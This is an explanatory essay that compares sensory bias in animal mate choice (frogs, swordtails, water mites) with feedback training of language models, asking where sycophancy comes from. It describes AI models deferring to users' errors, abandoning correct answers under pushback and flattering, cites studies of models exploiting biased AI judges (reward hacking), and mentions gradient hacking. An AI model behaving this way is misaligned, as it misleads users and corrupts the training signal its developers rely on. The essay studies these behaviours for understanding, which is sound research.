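# Sensory bias and feedback training: how rewards draw out tendencies a language model already has

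## What are sensory bias and feedback training?

In evolutionary biology, a sensory bias is a tendency to respond more strongly to some stimuli than to others, which exists before the signal that comes to benefit from it. Biologists who study sexual selection use it as one explanation of why animals find particular colours, calls and ornaments attractive. In artificial intelligence, feedback training is the stage in which people, or programs standing in for them, judge a language model's answers, and developers adjust the model to make the better-judged answers more likely. Models trained this way often flatter their users and agree with them too readily. In both settings, something with preferences selects among variants, and the variants change as a result. No established literature applies sensory bias directly to feedback training, so the parallel is an inference and may hold only in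 part.

### Mate choice and sensory bias

Charles Darwin proposed sexual selection to explain traits that were a problem for natural selection because they seem to make survival harder, such as the peacock's tail. (A trait is any measurable property, such as the length of a tail.) Ryan (2023), in *Sexual Selection and the Animal's Mating Mind*, points out that both kinds of selection need variation, selection and inheritance. They differ only in the selection step, where natural selection favours variants that survive better and sexual selection favours variants that mate more. Some of that extra mating comes from beating rivals, and the rest comes from mate choice, in which members of one sex, usually the females, pick among members of the other.

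The long-tailed widowbird, an African weaverbird, is a clear example. A breeding male has tail feathers about half a metre long, while his wing measures about 15 centimetres. In 1982 the biologist Malte Andersson trimmed the tails of some males and glued the cut feathers onto others. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026), a paper on AI training, describes the experiment. The males with lengthened tails had more mating success. Males with shortened tails held their territories just as long, which suggests that the difference came from the females' choice rather than fights between males. In animal communication terms, the male is the signaller, who produces the signal, and the female is the receiver, who perceives it and responds.

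Andersson's result establishes that females prefer long tails. Why they do is a separate matter, and biologists have four main answers, which Fry (2022), in *A reexamination of theoretical arguments…*, a paper on how mate preferences evolve, sets side by side:

- On the direct-benefits account, the trait indicates something useful that the male can provide, such as high fertility or parental care.
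- On the good-genes account, it indicates heritable quality, so that choosy females have healthier offspring.
- On the runaway account, which goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher, choosy females gain because their sons inherit the attractive trait and mate more in their turn.
- On the sensory-bias account, the preference is a by-product of selection on the female's senses for some other purpose, such as finding food or avoiding predators.

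The first three accounts all require choosiness to bring some advantage through the mate it secures, while the fourth does not. *Inferred Attractiveness*, a paper on mate-choice models, allows that more than one account may be true of the same species, and biologists still disagree about how much each one matters. Ryan accepts that good-genes selection happens but reports that estimates of its effect in nature are relatively small. Fry thinks the sensory bias account is the theoretically weaker one, because he expects selection on preference to be less effective in the long run under sensory bias than under either kind of benefit.

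*The evolution of preference strength under sensory bias* distinguishes two origins of sensory bias. Some biases are adaptive because natural selection favoured a response to food or to signs of danger, and a male trait that resembles the food can then trigger that response. Others are "hidden preferences", which selection never favoured and which follow from how the animal's physiology works.

A sensory bias is a tendency in the receiver. It may lead to sensory exploitation, in which a signal evolves because it triggers that existing tendency. *Sensory Exploitation Hypothesis* (Taylor and Hunter, 2016) lists sensory bias, sensory drive and sensory trap as synonyms of its title, but keeping the terms separate is more useful. In sensory exploitation the tendency comes before the signal, so biologists studying the best-known cases, the calls of túngara frogs and the tails of swordtail fish,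 have tried to find out whether the preference is older than the signal.

A sensory trap is a signal that triggers a response useful in another context. In one species of fiddler crab, males build mud pillars beside their burrows. A female crossing open ground tends to head for upright objects, where she can hide from predators, and if the object is a pillar, she ends up next to a male. Sensory drive is a much broader model. The glossary of *Endless forms of sexual selection* defines it as covering the evolutionary interactions among environment, sensory system and courtship signals, including pre-existing bias and exploitation. For example, if a fish population moves into murkier water, selection may retune its eyes for finding food there. This may change which males stand out, and male colours may then change as well.

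In this literature, the words "exploitation" and "trap" don't imply intent or harm. The female crab beside the pillar, for example, may well be safer there than she was in the open.

### One prompt through the stages of training

Suppose a user types, "I think Sydney is the capital of Australia. Here is the opening paragraph of my essay about the city. What do you think of it?" (The capital is Canberra.) The model's reply depends on how much training it has had.

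Developers begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues documents and has no particular habit of answering questions. Given part of an essay, it might produce the rest of the essay, a teacher's comments, or the next post in a forum. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

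A base model is a probability distribution over continuations of a text. If the text describes a teacher reading a student's essay that contains a geography mistake, the teacher will praise the essay in some samples and correct the mistake in others. This spread is the model's standing variation, the biological term for differences already present in a population, on which selection can act.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers write or collect example prompts with good answers and continue training the model on them, still by next-token prediction and without feedback. This mostly teaches the model the format, so it now replies to the user about the essay. The model also learns the style of the examples, so if many of them are warm and encouraging, its own answers are more likely to be too.

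It enters with the reward model. Developers sample two answers to the same prompt and ask a rater which is better. Say that one answer praises the vivid description of the harbour and suggests a smoother second sentence, while the other begins by pointing out that the capital is Canberra. The rater picks one. After a great many such comparisons, developers train a second model to give each answer a numerical score, or reward, from which the raters' choices can be predicted. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write in this form:

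$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are the two answers, $r$ is the reward, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y$. This probability is 50% if the two scores are equal, about 73% if $y$ scores one point higher, and about 88% if it scores two points higher. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score is meaningful only relative to another.

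That formula has no term for truth. The reward model learns whatever features of an answer predict the rater's choice, including features the rater would not endorse. If raters chose the praising answer over the correcting one 60% of the time, the best-fitting scores would rate the praising answer higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.4 points. Whether real raters prefer praise is an empirical question.

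The last step is preference training, meaning any training on judgments of which answers are better. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Developers don't let this run freely. The reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and Lambert warns that optimising hard against a proxy tends to go wrong. So the standard objective, again in the notation of Shapira and colleagues (except that $\pi_0$ here stands for the starting model), sets reward against a penalty for moving away:

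$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The new model is $\pi$, and the starting model $\pi_0$ is usually the one that came out of SFT. KL divergence measures how far the first distribution has moved from the second. The number $\beta$ is the optimisation pressure: a larger $\beta$ shrinks the penalty and lets reward dominate. (Much of the technical literature puts $\beta$ in front of the KL term instead, so that a larger value means *less* pressure. It is worth checking which convention a paper follows.)

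For example, suppose the starting model praises the essay without correcting it 20% of the time, and the reward model scores praise one point above correction. Raising the share of praise to 40% gains 0.2 points of average reward at a KL divergence of about 0.10. Raising it to 90% gains 0.7 points at a divergence of about 1.15. With $\beta = 1$, the gain exceeds the penalty only for the smaller increase. With $\beta = 4$, the penalty on the larger increase falls to about 0.29, which makes it the better of the two.

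Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. The trick is algebraic. The objective above has an exact solution, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$. Turn that around and the reward of an answer equals $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Put this into the Bradley–Terry formula and the common term cancels:

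$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_0(y'\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Every quantity on the right comes from the language model and its starting version, so developers can train directly on the pairs, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The model still picks up the rater's leanings, because the pairs reflect them.

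Developers use AI graders as well as human raters, and some products collect votes from users. "Judge" here means any person or system that scores the outputs, including a reward model. Many developers now add a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from a check such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

### Sycophancy and its forms

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. The Sydney prompt can produce most forms of it. Deference is moving towards a claim already in the prompt, as when an assistant that names Canberra when asked neutrally discusses the essay as though Sydney were the capital. Capitulation is abandoning a stated answer after the user objects. For example, the assistant names Canberra, the user writes "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", and the assistant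 apologises and switches to Sydney. Flattery, such as calling a flat paragraph brilliant, doesn't require a factual error.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measure deference and capitulation separately. To measure deference, they present a multiple-choice question with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" and compare the probabilities of the options. To measure capitulation, they let the model answer and then object. The separation matters because a model can have one habit without the other. SycEval, a test built on user rebuttals, classifies a switch from a right answer to a wrong one as "regressive" and a switch from wrong to right as "progressive". Only regressive switches are clearly errors.

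Flattery is harder to score, since there may be no correct answer to compare with. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark of *social* sycophancy, the excessive protection of a user's self-image. The benchmark checks whether a reply to a request for advice validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance, or accepts the user's framing of the problem without challenge. Any of these can be polite and appropriate. Lambert gives an example of two replies to someone panicking about a presentation, one blunt and one sympathetic, and most people would want the sympathetic one. But a sympathetic reply is sycophantic when it offers sympathy in place of something the user needed to know.

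When such behaviour grows during training against the developers' wishes, it is a case of drift from intended values. This drift has a direction, unlike genetic drift in biology, which is random change in a population. Shapira and colleagues use "behavioral drift" in this sense, and in their analysis the direction depends on which of the starting model's answers earn high rewards.

When a model becomes more flattering under feedback, it may have had the tendency already, the judge's taste may have drawn it out, or training may have created it. Lambert's "elicitation" view of post-training, on which the later stages amplify what the base model already contains, fits the first two possibilities, though he expects it to hold mainly for lighter training than frontier models now receive. The evidence is mixed. Yang and colleagues followed three open models through their stages and found that after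 SFT, before any preference training, sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. But *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled at the DPO stage in OLMo 3 7B, a model that Yang and colleagues also tested, with different benchmarks. There is also some evidence that training can create the tendency. Soubki and colleagues rewarded a small model only for correct arithmetic, and when the hints in its training prompts were right at least half the time, it ended up following almost every wrong hint as well.

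## Did animals' preferences exist before the signals that exploit them?

If females came to prefer a male trait through good genes or Fisher's runaway process, the preference and the trait should have evolved together. Sensory exploitation requires the preference to come first. Biologists can't test the preferences of ancestral females, so they present the trait to females of living related species whose males lack it, and use the response to infer whether the preference existed before the trait.

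### The túngara frog's ear

Ryan (1990), in *Signals, Species, and Sexual Selection*, describes the two parts of the male túngara frog's mating call. A "whine" slides from 900 Hz down to 400 Hz in about 400 milliseconds. Up to six "chucks" may follow, each a burst of about 30 milliseconds with a much richer mix of frequencies. The whine alone attracts females, but chucks alone don't. Ryan later estimated that adding a single chuck to the whine makes the call about five times as attractive.

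Females also prefer lower-pitched chucks. Ryan showed this with synthetic calls that differed only in the pitch of their chucks. Bigger frogs tend to have deeper calls because their vocal cords are heavier, so this preference helps big males. Over two breeding seasons, larger males did mate more.

The best-known explanation concerns the frog's inner ear, which has two organs that respond to airborne sound. The whine mainly stimulates the amphibian papilla, which is most sensitive to frequencies below about 1,500 Hz. The basilar papilla is most sensitive to higher frequencies, where the chuck has much of its energy. In 1990 Michael Ryan, James Fox, Walter Wilczynski and Stanley Rand reported in *Nature* that the female's basilar papilla responds best at about 2,130 Hz, which is lower than the average chuck's peak of about 2,550 Hz. A deeper-than-average chuck is therefore closer to the frequency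 this organ responds to best.

That could explain the preference for deep chucks, but not whether the tuning or the chucks came first. The team therefore looked at *Engystomops coloradorum*, a close relative whose males never chuck. Its basilar papilla has nearly the same best frequency, about 2,230 Hz. If both species inherited this tuning from an ancestor that didn't chuck, then chucks can't have shaped it. *Revisiting Ryan et al. 1990*, Sridhar's 2017 interview with Ryan, presents the result as evidence for a third hypothesis about female choice, alongside runaway selection and natural selection. Ryan and Rand later added three túngara chucks to the end of *E. coloradorum* males' calls, and *E. coloradorum* females preferred these to the ordinary calls.

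Frog-eating bats find male frogs by their calls, and they are also about five times as attracted to calls with chucks as to calls without them. Bats don't need to judge a frog's quality as a mate, so their response suggests that part of the chuck's appeal is that it is easy to notice or locate, though bats may be attracted to it for reasons that don't apply to female frogs.

### Working out the order from a family tree

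To work out when a trait evolved, biologists generally favour the history with the fewest changes, a rule they call parsimony. If females in two related species prefer an ornament that males have in only one of them, the simplest history needs two changes. The preference appeared in the common ancestor, and the ornament appeared later on one branch. If the preference evolved separately in each species, the history needs three changes.

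Another three-step history is harder to dismiss. The common ancestor may have had both the preference and the ornament, and one species may then have lost the ornament. Male ornaments seem easier to lose than the preferences for them, perhaps because natural selection acts more strongly on males. A good test therefore also needs more distant relatives, to show whether the ancestor had the ornament.

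Alexandra Basolo carried out a thorough version of the test with swordtails and ran into this problem. Swordtails and platyfish belong to the freshwater fish genus *Xiphophorus*. Most male swordtails grow a "sword" from the lower edge of the tail fin, but male platyfish don't. A sword can be as long as the rest of the fish and has black stripes around a yellow, orange or green centre. Female green swordtails prefer males with longer swords.

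In *The Phylogenetic Distribution of a Female Preference*, Basolo (1996) surgically attached a complete imitation sword, with stripes and a yellow centre, to one male platyfish and a transparent piece of the same length to another. Both males had surgery and swam with an attachment, so neither factor could explain a difference. All six southern platyfish females and all six variable platyfish females preferred the male with the visible sword. The samples are tiny, and six out of six is the smallest unanimous result that passes the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.03), but both species produced it.

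Most specialists then used a family tree in which platyfish and swordtails had a swordless ancestor, so the preference for swords seemed older than the sword. In 1994 another team used partial sequences of three genes to build a tree that placed platyfish among the swordtails. The team also counted a short, colourless projection on some platyfish tails as a sword. Under this interpretation, the ancestor of the whole genus had a sword, and platyfish females might have kept their preference from a time when their own males had one.

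Basolo objected to the definition because a full sword consists of several parts, and the colourless projection has only a hint of one of them. She also tested females from another genus, *Priapella*, whose five known species all lack swords. Of 14 females, 13 preferred males with artificial swords. In another test, which paired each of 12 females with a single male, the time a female spent in courtship rose steeply with the length of the male's sword (a correlation of 0.9). These results support the view that the preference is older than the sword, whichever of the competing evolutionary trees is correct, unless the same preference evolved twice.

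Basolo (2002), in *Female discrimination against sworded males in a poeciliid fish*, gave the same choice to females of *Heterandria bimaculata*, another swordless species in the wider family, and they preferred males *without* swords. So a bias can also work against a new trait, and a researcher who had used only *Heterandria* as the outside species might have drawn the opposite conclusion about the ancestor. These experiments also don't show what the original preference was for. It may have been a general liking for large males, since a coloured sword makes a fish look longer.

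### Courtship that imitates food

The mating behaviour of water mites shows more clearly where a bias comes from. The female of *Neumania papillator*, a tiny freshwater predator, hunts by sitting still with her front legs raised and grabbing small crustaceans when she feels their vibrations. A courting male approaches and trembles his legs. She often turns towards him and clutches him as she would prey, and he then deposits packets of sperm near her.

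If the male is imitating food, a hungry female should respond more strongly. The biologist Heather Proctor tested this by feeding some females and not others. The hungry ones turned towards trembling males and clutched them more often. Hunger would give a female little reason to respond more eagerly if she were assessing the male as a father for her young, so the trembling is a sensory trap.

Hunger doesn't show which came first, so in *Sensory exploitation and the evolution of male mating behaviour* Proctor also built a family tree from 28 features of anatomy and behaviour. It covered *N. papillator*, nine other species of its family and three from outside it. Proctor then mapped hunting and courtship onto the tree. Such tests are rare. In *The evolution of female mate choice for complex calls in túngara frogs*, Ron (2008) could name only four groups of animals in which researchers had used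 a family tree to argue that the bias came before the trait: the frogs, the swordtails, the water mites and the goodeids, a family of fish.

Rodd (2002) found that guppies' innate attraction to orange objects accounted for almost all the observed variation in females' preference for orange males. Guppies eat orange fruit that falls into their streams, so their attraction to orange could have started with food. But this correlation alone doesn't show which preference is older, or whether selection on food caused both.

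### Ron's reanalysis of the frogs

After listing the four groups, Ron argued for removing the frogs. The original conclusion about the ancestor's preference was based on data from only two species in the genus. Ron tested females of three species whose males don't chuck. One speaker played each female a call of her own species, and the other played the same call with one túngara chuck added. Results from other researchers brought the total to eight species or populations.

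| Frog | Do its males chuck? | Females choosing the added chuck |
|---|---|---|
| Túngara frog (*E. pustulosus*) | Yes | 3,135 of 3,662 (86%) |
| *E. petersi*, Yasuní | Yes | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| *E. petersi*, Puyo | No | 15 of 22 (68%) |
| *E. petersi*, La Selva | No | 11 of 18 (61%) |
| *E. coloradorum* | No | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| *Physalaemus enesefae* | No | 12 of 27 (44%) |
| *Engystomops* species D | No | 6 of 19 (32%) |
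| *E. randi* | No | 5 of 19 (26%) |

Only two of the eight species show a statistically clear preference for the chuck, and they are the two whose males produce it. In Ron's reconstruction, both the chuck and the preference arose within one branch of the genus, probably more than once, and the ancestor of the whole genus had no preference. The chuck and the preference seem to have evolved together, as runaway or good-genes selection would predict.

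Ron's result for *E. coloradorum* conflicts with that of Ryan and Rand, who had found a preference in the same population. Ryan and Rand added three chucks to the species' call, which nearly doubles its sound energy, while Ron added one, which increases it by 29%. Frogs tend to prefer more energetic calls, so the females in the earlier study may simply have chosen the stronger sound. A defender of sensory exploitation could reply that a preference for strong sounds is itself an old bias that chucks might exploit. But one chuck adds only about 7% to the energy of a túngara call, which seems too little to explain a fivefold increase in attractiveness.

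Ron's measurements show that *E. coloradorum* males can add a high-pitched ending to their calls, which gives the call an upper peak at about 2,200 Hz. That is almost exactly the frequency where the basilar papilla is most sensitive, and Basolo had written that the males make no calls there. The ear's tuning may still be older than the chuck, but it may already have had a use. *E. randi* females mostly walked away from a call that gave their ears extra stimulation, so an ear's sensitivity is a poor guide to preference unless someone also tests what the animal chooses.

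Ron's claim that this shows "unequivocally" that the earlier scenario lacks support is too strong if it means that the ancestor had no preference. The main analysis counted a species as having a preference only if the result was statistically significant, and the samples were small. If 70% of a species' females truly preferred the chuck, a sample of 20 would reach significance only about 42% of the time. The analysis counted the Puyo frogs, at 68%, as having no preference. Half the species in the genus had no preference data, and when Ron filled those gaps at random, all 20 attempts left the ancestor's preference undetermined.

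Females may still have preferred the chuck before males produced it within the smaller branch that includes the túngara frog. A second method, which used the percentages themselves, estimated that 81% of females in that branch's ancestor preferred the chuck, and it remains unclear whether the males chucked. However, Ron found no support for an older preference in the genus's ancestor, even when using Ryan and Rand's result for *E. coloradorum*. The túngara frog remains good evidence that females prefer chucks, and deep ones in particular, but it is no longer a clear example of a preference that came before the signal.

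### A stricter standard

In 2005 Rebecca Fuller, David Houle and Joseph Travis pointed out that biologists were using sensory bias to explain both why signals look or sound as they do and why females have their preferences. In the first explanation, males evolve traits that stimulate females' senses. In the second, natural selection shaped those senses for other purposes. Even a perfect family tree showing that a preference is older than a sword would support the first explanation much more than the second, because the preference could have arisen through earlier mate choice, for example for a different ornament that has since disappeared.

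For the second claim, Fuller, Houle and Travis required that natural selection in other contexts be the main influence on the preference, and that sexual selection on the preference be negligible. A simplified equation from the genetics of measurable traits helps to show how demanding this is:

$$\Delta \bar p \;=\; \underbrace{B_{pf}\,\beta_f}_{\text{selection in another context}} \;+\; \underbrace{G_p\,\beta_p + I}_{\text{selection through mate choice}}$$

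Here $\Delta \bar p$ is the change in the average mating preference over one generation. $\beta_f$ is the strength of selection on some other response, such as a liking for red food, and $B_{pf}$ measures how much the same genes affect both that response and the mating preference. In the second part, $G_p$ is the genetic variation in the preference, $\beta_p$ is the direct gain or loss to females from choosing as they do, and $I$ covers the indirect effects through offspring, including good genes and runaway. The strict version of sensory bias requires the first part to be large and the second to be close to zero.

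Fuller, Houle and Travis described four kinds of study that would test these assumptions, and judged that it was still unclear how important sensory bias is in explaining preferences. In terms of the equation, a researcher has to measure selection on the other response, check whether the mating preference changes when that response does, and estimate what choosy females gain or lose through their mates and young. The experiments with swords and chucks measured none of these. The work on hungry mites comes closer to such a test, because the feeding response and the response to males seem to be the same behaviour.

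Fuller then examined $B_{pf}$ in a simulation, which she describes in *Testing the assumptions of the sensory bias model*. She selected artificial neural networks for preferring red food over yellow or blue, then tested whether they had also come to prefer red males. Small effects appeared under some conditions but not others. In *A Test of the Critical Assumption of the Sensory Bias Model* (2009), she adds that these links didn't constrain how the two preferences evolved together. Selection on feeding might influence where a mating preference starts, but the two could then diverge.

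This result is hard to reconcile with the close match in guppies. A simulated network may separate food from mates more easily than a real fish, whose eyes and brain do many jobs. Or the guppies' two preferences may match for reasons other than a shared mechanism. The simulation does show that selection on one behaviour doesn't necessarily change another that uses the same sensory system. This fits Fry's expectation that sensory bias has less lasting influence on preference than direct or genetic benefits do.

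### What later reviews and tests add

Biologists who support the idea have since broadened it. Many now write of "perceptual" rather than sensory biases, because memory and other processing in the brain also affect choice. Ryan reports that researchers have found such biases in every sense, some in the sense organs and others in brain circuits. Supporters also argue that a bias needn't harm the female, since following it often brings her direct benefits.

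That last argument makes sensory exploitation more plausible but the strict version of sensory bias less plausible. If females benefit from mating according to a bias, mate choice helps to maintain it, and sexual selection on the preference is no longer negligible.

The evidence for sensory drive is also uneven. The model's central prediction is that an animal's surroundings push its senses and signals in predictable directions. *25 years of sensory drive* (Cummings and Endler, 2018) describes an "explosion of research" since the model was formally stated in 1992, but the evidence leans towards aquatic animals, a pattern the subtitle calls a "watery bias". Water absorbs and scatters light strongly, so its effects on vision may be easier to predict.

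Biologists reported in 2026 that humans share acoustic preferences with other animals. Humans didn't evolve to choose mates by those animals' signals, so the overlap suggests that some general property of hearing is involved, although it doesn't show when the preference arose in any particular species. Pooled data from 375 species link more conspicuous sexual signals with greater attractiveness, better condition in the signaller and benefits to its mates, though publication bias may exaggerate some of these links. Even if a trait now gives reliable information about a male, it could have started by triggering an older bias.

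### What a claim of exploitation has to show

A sensory-bias explanation requires the preference to have existed before the signal. Among the cases here, the evidence for this is strongest in swordtails, because the preference also appears in a related genus whose lineage never had swords under any proposed evolutionary tree. Similarly, anyone who claims that flattery in language models exploits a bias in their judges would need to show that the judges favoured flattery before the models learned to supply it. Biologists can only infer the order from living relatives, but researchers studying language models could test it more directly by asking people to compare answers that no feedback-trained model wrote.

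A claim of exploitation also requires the bias to have an origin separate from the signal. Otherwise the two may have evolved together, and saying that the signal exploits the bias adds nothing. The evidence from water mites is more convincing on this point than the evidence from swordtails, because feeding explains why female mites respond to vibrations at all. If the claim is that natural selection on other behaviour produced the bias, Fuller, Houle and Travis's stricter standard applies as well.

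Finally, the sensory bias explanation requires that the trait spread *because of* the bias. A preference for swords in a swordless species shows that a sword would have been an advantage when it appeared, but not that this advantage made swords common. Swords might also have helped males in fights, for instance. The explanation is more plausible if males with the trait win more matings through female choice. There is plenty of evidence for this in túngara frogs, from experiments with synthetic calls that isolate the chuck and from two seasons of mating records in the wild. In these frogs, it remains unclear whether the preference came before the chuck.

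## Who is the signaller and who is the receiver when a model is trained on feedback?

Sensory exploitation needs a receiver with a bias and a signaller whose signal spreads because it triggers that bias. These roles are obvious in mate choice, but there are two reasonable ways to assign them in feedback training, and they lead to different claims about where flattery comes from. Both are inferences from the biology.

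| | Judge as receiver | Model as receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Signaller | The model in training | The user, or whoever writes the prompt |
| Signal | The model's answers | A cue in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B" or "Are you sure?" |
| Response | A higher score | Agreement, or a change of answer |
| Standing variation | The range of answers the model might give | The range of ways people phrase their prompts |
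| Preexisting bias | A taste the judge had before the model catered to it | A habit of going along with such cues, which the model had before preference training |
| What it explains | Why a trait becomes more common during training | Why particular prompts draw out deference or capitulation |

A model's flattering reply to the user who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia has two possible explanations. If the judge is the receiver, the model flatters because raters already liked praise, so training made praise more common. If the model is the receiver, it flatters because the user's opinion triggered a response it already had. That response may come from pretraining. A document that opens by calling Sydney the capital will usually go on as if that were true, so a model that follows the context predicts the next words better. If the response does come from pretraining, the user's remark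 is a sensory trap, like the trembling legs of a male water mite.

Saying that feedback training "exploits a bias the model already had" can easily confuse the signaller with the receiver. If the judge is the receiver, the sensory bias has to be in the judge. A base model's occasional praise is then standing variation, like the slightly longer tails that some widowbirds happened to grow, and it won't spread unless something favours it. Researchers would therefore look for the bias by studying raters and reward models. To test a claim that the model is the receiver, they would study how base models respond to cues.

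The model-as-receiver mapping also usually lacks an evolving signal, which is part of what biologists mean by exploitation, though it does include a bias and perhaps a trap. A male signal evolves because it works on females, but most users who mention an opinion aren't repeating a phrase that won agreement in the past. An exception would be people who discover wordings that make a model give in and then pass them on.

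### Peacocks, rat tails and Goodhart's law

Other writers have compared sexual selection with AI training. The broadest comparison is in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024), which starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In 1902, for example, French officials in Hanoi tried to reduce the number of rats by paying residents for each tail. Residents brought in thousands of tails, but tailless rats began to appear around the city, and some people bred rats for the bounty.

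John and colleagues describe such cases in terms of a regulator that pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal. In Hanoi, the officials were the regulator and the tails were the proxy. In mate choice, peahens select peacocks by their plumage, which stands in for the quality of their offspring. The agents don't need intentions, so the scheme also covers AI training, which John and colleagues include among their examples. For RLHF, the natural reading is that developers want accurate and helpful answers, and the reward score is their proxy.

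On this account, a proxy comes under pressure to diverge from the goal when the agents' success depends on the proxy and some ways of raising it serve the goal less well than others. Females of many bird and fish species prefer redder males, perhaps because red carotenoid pigments are a sign of good condition. But some male fish make a different red pigment that may be easier to produce, and some male birds have feather structures that intensify their colour without more pigment. Females can't always tell the difference. John and colleagues note that such pressure doesn't guarantee failure, because selection may also favour females that aren't fooled.

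A commentary published with the article disputes the peacock example. If a peahen's goal is to have as many grandchildren as possible, a large tail is an accurate guide, because her sons will inherit it and attract more mates. A healthier but duller son might leave her no grandchildren. In their reply, John and colleagues accept this view as valid but answer that a proxy fails or succeeds only relative to a chosen regulator, goal and agent. They add that a population on another island, where the runaway process never started, would waste less energy on tails and have greater average fitness.

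The same dispute arises with language models. Praise for the Sydney essay is a failure if the developers wanted accuracy, but it may be what the user wanted, so anyone who describes flattery as drift from intended values has to say whose intentions count. Both mappings can apply to the same model, because a regulator in one system can also be an agent in another, as when peahens choose males while competing among themselves. A judge that favours agreement selects for a model that responds more readily to users' opinions, and users then trigger that response.

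### What sensory bias adds

Goodhart's law implies that a proxy will get worse under pressure, but not in which direction. John and colleagues come close to an answer when they observe that a proxy inherits the biases and limitations of the physical system behind it. Sensory bias turns that observation into a prediction that traits should shift towards the preferences a researcher measures in the receiver before selection begins.

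A biologist who knew only that female platyfish judge males by imperfect cues could infer from Goodhart's law that males might evolve something attractive that doesn't make them better mates. This could be a stripe, a dance or a sword. Basolo's experiments narrow the prediction to a coloured sword. *Heterandria* females avoided sworded males, so the biologist would expect female choice to work against swords there.

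The equivalent test for language models is to find out whether judges favour praise, length or a confident tone, and then predict that training will increase whichever they favour. If the judges preferred corrections and the model still became more flattering, the prediction would be wrong, and a bias towards flattery among the judges couldn't explain the change.

In the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, whether training increases or reduces agreement depends on the starting model's answers as well as the judge's tastes. A judge might like agreement in general but give this model's agreeable answers low scores because they are badly written. Under weak optimisation pressure, comparing the average rewards of agreeing and correcting answers is enough to predict the direction. Under strong pressure, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can outweigh the rest, so agreement may increase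 even if it scores worse on average. Predictions of direction are therefore safest when training is mild.

### Runaway selection as a rival analogy

AI researchers who borrow from sexual selection have more often borrowed Fisher's runaway than sensory bias. In the forum post *Is Fisherian Runaway Gradient Hacking?*, Kidd asks whether the peacock's tail is an example of gradient hacking, a hypothetical process in which a model interferes with its training to preserve its own goals. Kidd answers no, because no agent in sexual selection chooses the proxy, but does see a resemblance in how the search gets stuck. Smaller tails would make peacocks more agile, but peahens' preference hides that advantage, because males with small tails get fewer mates. If the birds moved somewhere with more predators, they would fare worse than their plainer ancestors.

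Kidd takes this as a warning not to assume that a common trait in an AI system exists because it serves a purpose. The post also lists differences between the two processes. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's parameters, has no population, and natural and sexual selection are probably much noisier.

One commenter under the post objects that runaway doesn't make sense. If all females favour males with some moderate value of a trait, a mother's best choice is a male with that value, or a lower one if the trait reduces survival. The trait would then settle at a stable level. The objection is right if the preference stays fixed, but Fisher's process needs the preference to grow along with the trait, which can happen when offspring inherit both. A reward model that stays the same throughout training can't take part in such a process. Sensory bias doesn't need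 the preference to change, so it is the better comparison for a single training run.

Mattsson (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment (Student Abstract)*, comes closer to treating the judge as the receiver, though without using the term sensory bias. Mattsson builds a simple game-theoretic model of RLHF and applies replicator dynamics, equations in which strategies that do better than average become more common. In this model, training leads to aligned behaviour under ideal conditions but rewards misaligned behaviour if the human judge's choices are biased. This result follows from the model's assumptions, so it doesn't show whether real raters have such a bias.

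Soubki and colleagues use the widowbird for a different purpose. For them, its tail is an example of a trait that rises because it accompanies what selection rewards, without itself causing success. This is an odd choice, because in Andersson's experiment the tail itself seems to have attracted the females, which makes the bird a better example of a receiver's preference. (Soubki and colleagues count surviving descendants rather than matings as the reward, and the experiment is less direct evidence about those.)

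### Where the comparison is weakest

Mutations arise without regard to what an animal needs, and selection then acts on them. A gradient update changes a model's parameters in a direction calculated to increase reward. This difference is less of a problem for the comparison than it seems, because reinforcement learning also has an undirected step. In the method that Soubki and colleagues used, the model writes eight answers to each question, and the update favours those that score better than the rest of the group, so it can only use answers the model happened to write.

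If that is right, a judge's bias should have little effect when the model can hardly produce what the judge favours. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides some evidence for this from training runs with AI judges that had known biases. Once a model began to exploit its judge, the favoured behaviour rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps in every run but one. In that run, the judge favoured a strict format, and the proposed explanation is that Qwen3-4B, a small model, has difficulty generating such tightly structured text. One run is thin evidence, but the result is what the idea of standing variation would predict.

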